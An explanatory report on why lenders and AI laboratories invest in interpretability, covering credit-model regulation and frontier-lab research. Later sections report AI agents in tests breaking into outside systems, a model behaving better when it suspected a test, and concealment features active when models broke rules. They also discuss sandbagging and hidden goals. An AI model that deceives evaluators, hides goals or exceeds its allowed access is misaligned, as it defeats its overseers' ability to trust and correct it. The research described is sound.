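That change may reduce investment more than the withdrawal of the circulars does. A lender worried about disparate impact has to find out which inputs drive the gap between groups, and a tool that explains one refusal at a time is poorly suited to that. If the legal risk shrinks, lenders have less reason to pay for the deeper analysis, though they still have some. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending.

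### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

Massachusetts enforced the federal rule on notices two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. On 10 July 2025, the state's Attorney General announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who could borrow and at what price (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state did not rely on a new AI law. Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid litigation.

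The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how Earnest allegedly gave applicants inaccurate reasons for declining them. Employees who declined an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as school rank and type of degree. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When this model sometimes produced no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had declined the application, without any insight into that model.

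These failures take very different amounts of work to fix. Adding items to a menu is easy, and the Berlin bank's poor answers may have been about as easy to fix. But an employee who cannot tell why a model refused someone needs a better explanation method or a more readable model.

The settlement goes further than Regulation B, which lets a lender use any model as long as the reasons it gives are accurate. Earnest must adopt "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting" and be able to check each reason on every notice. The settlement does not define "interpretable", so it is unclear whether constrained boosted trees would qualify or only something like a scorecard.

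Earnest also has to spend money on people and records. It must:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair;
- test its lending models every year for unfair outcomes;
- keep an inventory of each model's training data and parameters;
- store the inputs and prediction for every application;
- review its own compliance within 180 days, correct any problems, and then report to the state every year for three years.

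This settlement is the most direct evidence in North America of an authority making a lender invest in interpretability, but it only shows what Earnest agreed to do. No public account appears to describe which models the company has used since. The $2.5 million also settled allegations about race, immigration status and inconsistent human decisions, so nobody can tell how much of it was for inaccurate notices.

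One of those other allegations illustrates the limits of readable models. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with inputs and weights chosen by people. One input was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Anyone who read the scorecard could have seen the input, but they would have had to compare outcomes between groups to see the harm.

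Part of that case would be harder to bring now, because the state relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for its claim about the college default rate, and Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. The federal legal basis for the allegations about inaccurate reasons has not changed.

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado statute will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Most of these duties, like the EU's duty to disclose personal data, require good records rather than insight into a model. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and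 debt collection.

### What examiners asked of banks from 2011

Banks faced pressure from examiners as well as applicants. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis and to banks' earlier reliance on complex models that underestimated losses and that too few independent people had challenged.

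SR 11-7 called for model validation in three parts: a judgement on whether the design made sense (conceptual soundness), a comparison of predictions with outcomes, and continuing monitoring. It also called for "effective challenge", which the regulators believed depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. The guidance discussed in detail separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers.

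These expectations created demand for validators, a different kind of specialist from those who write refusal notices. A validator needs to understand how a model works across all applicants, and had to be independent, so the bank could not rely on the team that built the model. The law firm Orrick writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance "drove substantial compliance investment", particularly in regular validation, documentation and organisational structure, but gives no figures.

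SR 11-7 was guidance, but banks had reason to treat it as a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as the American Banker piece notes.

It is much less certain how far SR 11-7 changed which models banks chose, and no published study appears to have isolated its effect. Banks had an incentive to choose readable models, because complex ones took more work to validate. In the European finance interviews, two managers at one bank avoided complex models that they believed supervisors had forbidden, and some US banks may have been equally cautious. But a bank could also keep a complex model and hire more validators. Choosing a readable model and hiring validators are both investments in understanding models, but a count of staff would capture only the hiring.

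### The replacement of SR 11-7

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but describes them much more briefly. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets; the old threshold was $1 billion.

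A footnote limits that promise. The agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An unsafe or unsound practice is roughly conduct that exposes a bank to an abnormal risk of loss. An examiner who finds that a lending model has had no independent review can no longer criticise the bank for departing from the guidance, but must argue that the lack of review endangers the bank or has led it to break a law.

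Regulation B is one such law. If a bank understands its credit model so poorly that it gives applicants false reasons for refusing them, the footnote leaves the agencies free to act. The duty to give reasons therefore now constrains lending models more firmly than the guidance on models does. But the duty covers less, because a bank can give accurate reasons for each refusal without knowing whether the model will still work in a recession.

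The agencies mention interpretability once in the new guidance, when discussing conceptual soundness. They suggest that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. They do not name any measures or set a standard. A bank could choose the comparison, which requires no insight into how the model works.

Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) fall outside the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. Boosted trees and other conventional machine learning remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to a credit score built from 500 named inputs but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements, even though the language model is harder to interpret.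 Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

Other changes make validation cheaper. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure, which weakens the case for a separate validation department. SR 26-2 also allows light treatment of models that a bank considers immaterial. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded SR 11-7 and 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

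To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank has 300 models and spends four weeks of staff time a year validating each one. That takes 1,200 weeks, or about 26 people who each work 46 weeks. If the bank classes 180 of the models as immaterial and spends only half a week a year monitoring each of them, the total falls to 570 weeks, or about 12 people. The other 120 models, which would include those that decide on loans, still get four weeks each. Classing 60% of models as immaterial is plausible, since British financial firms rated a similar share of their AI uses as low in materiality. A bank could therefore halve its validation staff without understanding its lending models any less well.

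The effect on banks' choice of models could go either way. Federal Reserve guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk, so a simple model still gets lighter oversight. But if banks validate less thoroughly, complex models become less expensive to use and therefore more attractive. A bank that switched from a scorecard to boosted trees for this reason would need explanation software for its refusal notices. It would spend less on validators and more on this software, and its staff would probably understand the new model less well than they understood the scorecard.

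### What banks have done since

There is little evidence yet of how banks have responded. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that banks were revisiting their model risk management. Orrick advises them to review policies built around fixed validation cycles and structural independence, and to remove from their inventories tools that no longer count as models. Both firms sell advice on the subject, and neither says how many banks have changed anything. No published figures appear to show cuts in validation staff, changes in the mix of models or savings reported to investors since April. Banks' 2026 annual reports, which might mention them, will not come out until early 2027.

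Banks have reasons to move slowly. A future administration could restore the old guidance, and a bank that had dismissed its validators would have to rehire when people with the right skills are scarce. Examiners may also keep asking about testing and independent challenge, as the American Banker piece predicts.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that gives its examiners new questions to ask about how banks use AI. The title follows a recent executive order, and the OCC uses the term to mean what most people call artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework covers credit decisions and supplements existing model risk practices without setting expectations for banks. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance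 for examiners*, observes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it does not bind them.

The framework may do little to encourage interpretability. Examiners are to adjust their work to the importance of each use of AI, and a bank may classify a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much power the bank gives it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. An opaque model and an interpretable one that do the same job could therefore receive the same risk rating, whereas under SR 26-2 the opaque model's complexity would count against it.

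### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published *Guideline E-23*, its revised guidance on model risk, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. According to the law firm DWW's *New guidance for AI models*, the earlier version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers anything that processes input data to generate results.

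E-23 covers explainability at several stages of a model's life. The owner of an AI model should consider how much explainability it needs before it is built. Developers should follow explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers may assess whether the outputs are explainable enough for their intended use. At deployment, staff should pass the explanations to the people who need them.

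The guideline also makes senior managers responsible for having people with the right skills, particularly for new technologies such as AI. An institution should be able to show that it has the structure and resources for sound governance, so a tight budget would be a poor excuse for lacking them. But the requirements scale with an institution's size and risk, so a small insurer need not do as much as a large bank.

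| | US: SR 26-2 | Canada: Guideline E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 17 April 2026 | 1 May 2027 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Included |
| Explainability | One mention of interpretability measures, as an option | Considered at design, development, review and deployment |
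| Reviewers | Independent enough to be objective | Independent of model development |
| Staff and resources | No evidence required | Institutions should be able to show they are adequate |

E-23 is less strict than the table might suggest. It is a principles-based guideline and specifies no fines. OSFI's *Backgrounder* stresses that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach. An institution can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the decision, so a bank may keep a black-box model and limit its use.

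During the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, institutions asked for allowances when vendors of purchased models refuse to hand over documentation. According to the guideline's covering letter, OSFI declined and left each institution to obtain what it needs. This could give Canadian banks more bargaining power with vendors, because a vendor that refuses may lose every large bank in the country. A small institution that negotiates alone may find that the vendor would rather lose the sale than hand over the documentation.

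Institutions also asked for more guidance on explainability, which OSFI added, and for three years to prepare instead of the twelve months first proposed. When OSFI set the date, it noted that many institutions had already begun work on the reforms in the November 2023 draft. If so, the prospect of a rule changed what they did more than three years before it applied. But OSFI was relying on what the institutions told it, and it did not report how much they had spent or whether any of the work concerned explainability.

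### What a comparison of US and Canadian banks could show

The two countries have similar banks and are moving in opposite directions, so researchers could compare how their banks change. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one country from the change in the other:

(Canada after − Canada before) − (US after − US before)

Suppose that 60 per cent of the lending models in each country were inherently interpretable before the rules diverged, and that the share later rose to 65 per cent in Canada and fell to 50 per cent in the United States. The difference between the two changes is 5 − (−10), or 15 percentage points. A development that affected both countries equally, such as a cheaper explanation tool, would not alter this difference. Because both countries changed their rules, the 15 points could not be divided between Canada's tightening and the US relaxation.

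Choosing the "before" year is difficult. Canadian institutions began preparing after the 2023 draft, so a comparison that starts in 2025 would miss some of the effect. US banks had 15 years to build up their validation departments and may take several more to shrink them.

Staffing ratios could also mislead, because the regulators changed what counts as a model. Suppose a Canadian bank and a US bank each have 50 validators and 500 models. If the Canadian bank adds 500 newly covered systems to its inventory, it goes from one validator for every ten models to one for every 20. If the US bank removes 100 simple tools, it has one for every eight. The US bank would then look more careful, although neither bank had hired or dismissed anyone. Researchers would need to apply the same definition of a model in both countries.

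Other differences would be harder to remove. A few large banks dominate Canadian lending, so a decision by one of them could shift the national average. Several also own banks in the United States and may prefer a single set of procedures for both countries, which would make the rules' effect look smaller than it is. Colorado's law starts four months before E-23 and could push US lenders towards more disclosure just as federal guidance becomes less strict. Data would also be hard to get, since banks do not publish their model inventories.

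A comparison within the United States would avoid some of this. Regulation B requires both banks and non-bank lenders to give applicants reasons for adverse decisions, but the banking agencies' model guidance does not apply to non-bank lenders. If banks cut back on validation after April 2026 and similar non-bank lenders did not, the new guidance would be a likely cause. Researchers would still have to allow for state settlements like Earnest's, which can require a non-bank lender to manage its models much as regulators once expected banks to under SR 11-7.

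## Why AI laboratories pay for interpretability research without a rule requiring it

The EU, California and New York regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but none requires those companies to do interpretability research. Several companies pay for it anyway. Their work is mainly mechanistic interpretability, which is very different from the refusal letters that regulators expect from lenders.

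### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. These duties already apply, unlike the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems. Providers must assess and reduce risks such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The drafters wrote its safety chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

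The text of that chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes close to interpretability in three places:

- Developers must treat "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk.
- Teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.
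- The examples of safety measures include emerging methods for making a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) more transparent.

A developer could satisfy the first with a paragraph in a risk assessment and the second by granting access that nobody uses. The third is optional. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks and adversarial testing but no interpretability method. Management must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power, but the Code doesn't require any of these resources to go to interpretability.

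The Code could still come to require interpretability indirectly. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. If examining a model's activations became the best way to detect this deception, a company that didn't use the method might break its commitments. A laboratory that shows the method works may therefore raise the legal standard for itself and its competitors.

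California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework on ten subjects, none of which is interpretability. The subjects include dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, cybersecurity and risks from using models internally. When they release a new model, these developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

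A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and must not make misleading statements about whether it does. A company that promises in its framework to examine every model's internals before release therefore turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. This makes the promise more credible to outsiders, but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It requires a published framework from large developers and a transparency report before each new model, according to MultiState's *New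 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so the requirements could become more specific later.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
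| Duty to do interpretability research | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's penalties are a tenth of those in the act's first version. The EU's maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue is $15 million, 15 times California's maximum for one violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum rises to $1.5 billion, while California's stays at $1 million.

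### The first months of EU enforcement

The European Commission can now request information, test models, order safety measures, fine companies and have a model withdrawn from the market, but it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100.

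The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. During tests in the summer, the companies' AI agents reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Because the Act exempts research, legal experts have questioned whether it covers these incidents.

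The case concerns containment and risk assessment rather than interpretability. It could still increase demand for interpretability, because an investigator will want to know why the agents acted as they did. The Code already commits signatories to analyse the root cause of serious incidents, but a company can base that analysis on records of what the agents did and wrote, without examining their activations. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

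### Anthropic's target for 2027

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the most ambitious public commitment to interpretability. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive, its weaknesses and its hidden knowledge. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

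The essay describes sparse autoencoders, the method on which much of this hope then rested. Anthropic's researchers had found that most neurons in a language model responded to a confusing mixture of words and ideas. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of "features" and describes each set of activations using only a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, often with the help of another AI model.

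Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million were at most about 3 per cent of the total. The researchers had also begun tracing circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which helped trigger the one for Austin.

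To test whether interpretability tools could find a fault, one group at Anthropic trained a problem into a model and other groups tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The groups also had other methods, so the exercise does not show that they needed interpretability.

Anthropic has since used these tools on models it was about to release. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, researchers found internal features related to the suspicion that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests, so its ordinary test results had probably made it look slightly better behaved than it was. Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview reported that internal features related to concealment were active in some rare episodes in which earlier versions of the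 model had broken rules. Both assessments gained information from the internal features that the models' answers alone did not provide. These findings did not lead Anthropic to withhold either model.

It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic meets its 2027 target, because Amodei does not define "most" or "reliably". He also bets that a dependable brain scan for advanced AI is five to ten years away, which would be 2030 to 2035. The 2027 target must therefore be either more modest than such a scan or a goal he considered unlikely to be met. He gives no budget or staff numbers, but says Anthropic is also investing in interpretability start-ups.

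### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind has disclosed unusually specific figures for Gemma Scope, the free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders it released for its Gemma 2 models in July 2024. Training the autoencoders took about 15 per cent as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the researchers stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

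These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and Google trained this model on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

Fifteen per cent of that is about 6.5 × 10²² operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the work would take about 45,000 chip-hours and cost $90,000. Storing the activations at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $450,000 a month. The prices are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out failed experiments and salaries. A few specialists could easily cost more in a year than the chips. Computing costs are much higher for research on much larger models.

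In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to research on sparse autoencoders, after testing them on the practical problem of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team compared classifiers that used the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, which multiplies each raw activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from its training data, where the autoencoder classifiers did clearly worse. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

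Linear probes had outperformed sparse autoencoders and were simpler and needed less compute, so the team moved its effort elsewhere. It did not conclude that autoencoders were useless, since they can suggest features nobody had thought to look for, without the labelled examples a probe needs of its target. Google DeepMind released a larger collection of autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. That month, the team also explained that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress.

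The company does not appear to publish the team's size or budget. A total budget would also be a poor measure of commitment, because a team that changes its priorities and replaces autoencoders with probes might spend less and detect more.

### What OpenAI discloses

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, whose work included interpretability, and publicly promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

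OpenAI's researchers continued to publish. In June 2024 they described a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation, so the features had missed much of what GPT-4 was doing. In 2025 OpenAI researchers identified an internal feature for a kind of "misaligned persona", which helped explain why training a model on incorrect answers in one narrow area could make it behave badly in others.

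In November 2025 the researchers took a different approach and trained small language models in which almost all the connections between neurons were set to zero. They could trace how such a model performed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. But the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with similar abilities, so a laboratory that built its main product this way could not compete. A lender, by contrast, may give up little or no accuracy by using a readable scorecard.

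OpenAI does not appear to disclose how many people now work on interpretability or how much it spends on them. The published research shows that the work continues, but not whether it has grown as fast as the company.

### Goodfire and outside funding

Interpretability is the main business of Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its early product, Ember, let customers inspect and adjust a model's behaviour through the features inside it. Goodfire has worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on detecting personal information in messages, and with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, on a model that processes DNA sequences.

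The two projects are evidence of different kinds of demand. Rakuten needed a filter that worked reliably and cheaply, and might have bought one that nobody could interpret. The Arc Institute wanted to know what its model had learned about biology, which it could find out only through interpretability. Goodfire does not appear to publish its revenue or what these customers paid. The $200 million reflects what investors expect the business to be worth, and they could be wrong.

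Public and charitable funders also support the field, in smaller amounts. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to a project at Northeastern University that lets academics run experiments on the internals of large open models. In 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for AI safety research across 21 areas, several of them related to interpretability. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Interpretability's share of these last two sums is unclear. Amodei thinks the field suits universities well because researchers can study many parts of it without huge computing power.

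### Safety beliefs

Ordinary tests give weak evidence of a model's intentions, because a model that deceives people might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. The safety argument for interpretability is that internal evidence does not depend on the model's honesty in the same way. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives this argument some support, because suppressing the model's suspicion of a test changed its behaviour.

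Interpretability can be worth funding on these grounds even if it is fallible. A probe that catches half of the deceptive answers that other checks miss would be valuable, even though it could not show that a model was safe. The case for funding also doesn't depend on any particular method, so Google DeepMind's researchers could give up on one and keep the same aim.

Timing is the best evidence that such beliefs matter. Amodei recalls that the founders made interpretability central to Anthropic's direction, and the company was working on it in 2021, before it had a product to sell and before any of the three laws existed. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but early publications from the team support it.

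Google DeepMind's behaviour is also consistent with concern about safety. It announced that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a simpler method, which it would have had little reason to do if it had funded them mainly for publicity. But concern about safety does not determine how much a laboratory spends. OpenAI publicly described the control of very powerful AI as an urgent problem, yet the team it created to solve it ran short of computing power.

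### Commercial use

Amodei writes openly that Anthropic planned to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. He also writes that AI cannot legally be used for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, because it is opaque.

That overstates the legal obstacle, since US lenders may use complex models if they give applicants specific and accurate reasons. Mechanistic interpretability would help lenders only if it produced more accurate reasons than their explanation layers do, at an acceptable cost. Turning a map of a language model's features into a reason that a refused applicant can use would take much more work.

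Interpretability can also make money indirectly, by improving the models a laboratory already sells. Fortune (2026) observed that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which businesses value. Those precautions include much more than interpretability, and no laboratory appears to report how much its interpretability team has added to sales or saved.

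The savings from interpretability research could be large. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million a year on a second language model that checks every conversation for misuse. A linear probe adds very little cost because it uses activations that the first model has already computed. If the probe could safely clear 90 per cent of conversations without using the second model, the laboratory would save almost $18 million a year, enough to employ 17 researchers at a full cost of $1 million each. These figures are invented, but savings of this kind could pay for the research even if no customer ever bought an explanation.

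### Recruitment and reputation

Anthropic's essay is also a job advertisement. Amodei says this is an ideal time to join the field, appeals to neuroscientists in particular and mentions open positions on his team. Free tools such as Gemma Scope may also help Google recruit, because students who learn interpretability on its models are potential hires.

Public demonstrations attract attention too. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until a version of Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Fortune described a later essay by Amodei as partly a "novella-length marketing message", without suggesting he was insincere.

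Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company funds interpretability research for its reputation or because it believes the work matters, since safety work improves a company's reputation only if people think the company means it. Unpublished research would be better evidence of belief, because it cannot impress anybody outside the company, but outsiders do not know how much of it there is. Recruitment is probably a better explanation for why laboratories publish their research than for why they do it, because a company could attract AI specialists with many other projects.

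### Expected regulation

A company that expects a rule may start preparing years ahead, as some Canadian lenders reportedly did for Guideline E-23. Frontier laboratories had no comparable draft rule to prepare for. Amodei argued against making interpretability tests compulsory because he thought the methods were too immature for anyone to know what a law should require.

Instead, he wanted governments to require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. Five months later, California enacted the requirement to publish safety practices, but not the part about interpretability. He also asked for controls on exporting advanced chips to China, to give democracies a lead that they could partly use to work on interpretability.

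Disclosure would suit a company that already invests heavily. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, companies that disclose can face fewer audits. Anthropic might attract customers and recruits, who could see that its competitors did less. Anthropic therefore stands to gain from the policy it recommends, though the policy could still be a good one.

Expected regulation cannot easily explain why the laboratories began this research, but it may affect how they use it now. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and breaches of the underlying duties can bring fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, so developers have some reason to include checks of a model's internals in their assessments. They also have a legal reason to avoid such checks. Ramakrishnan describes a fear of lawsuits, and a record of "concealment" features would interest a plaintiff's lawyer. That fear has not stopped Anthropic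 from publishing such findings.

### Time pressure and research that pays for itself

Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and his own dates suggested that interpretability would lose. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If a dependable brain scan of AI models arrives between 2030 and 2035, it will come three to nine years after that. He hoped export controls would provide a lead of one or two years, which is shorter than even the three-year gap.

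Competition makes the problem worse because a laboratory that delays a model to study it may lose customers to one that does not. More money helps only partly, because a company can hire more researchers and buy more chips but cannot study a model's internals before the model exists, and each new model may need fresh analysis. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, which may be enough to run established probes but is very little time to investigate an unfamiliar feature.

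If interpretability pays for itself, competition could speed it up. Laboratories would fund it for the same reason they fund faster chips, and Goodfire's investors are investing on a similar premise. This argument is convincing for tools that lower costs or fix faults customers notice, such as a cheap probe that detects misuse or private data.

The commercial incentive is much weaker for the work that matters most to Amodei's safety case. A customer notices when a model leaks personal information, but not when it conceals a goal that has never affected the customer's work. Much of the benefit of detecting such a goal would go to people who never paid for the model. A laboratory under commercial pressure therefore has reason to fund the quick and measurable parts of interpretability and neglect the slow search for unknown problems.

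The laboratories' decisions are consistent with this but do not prove it. Google DeepMind moved towards problems with measurable results, although its stated reasons were scientific. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a long-term mission and a public promise of computing power, but Leike wrote when he resigned that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". Anthropic continued to pursue the more ambitious goal, but it sells models to businesses that value reliability, so it may have sacrificed less by doing so than a competitor would.
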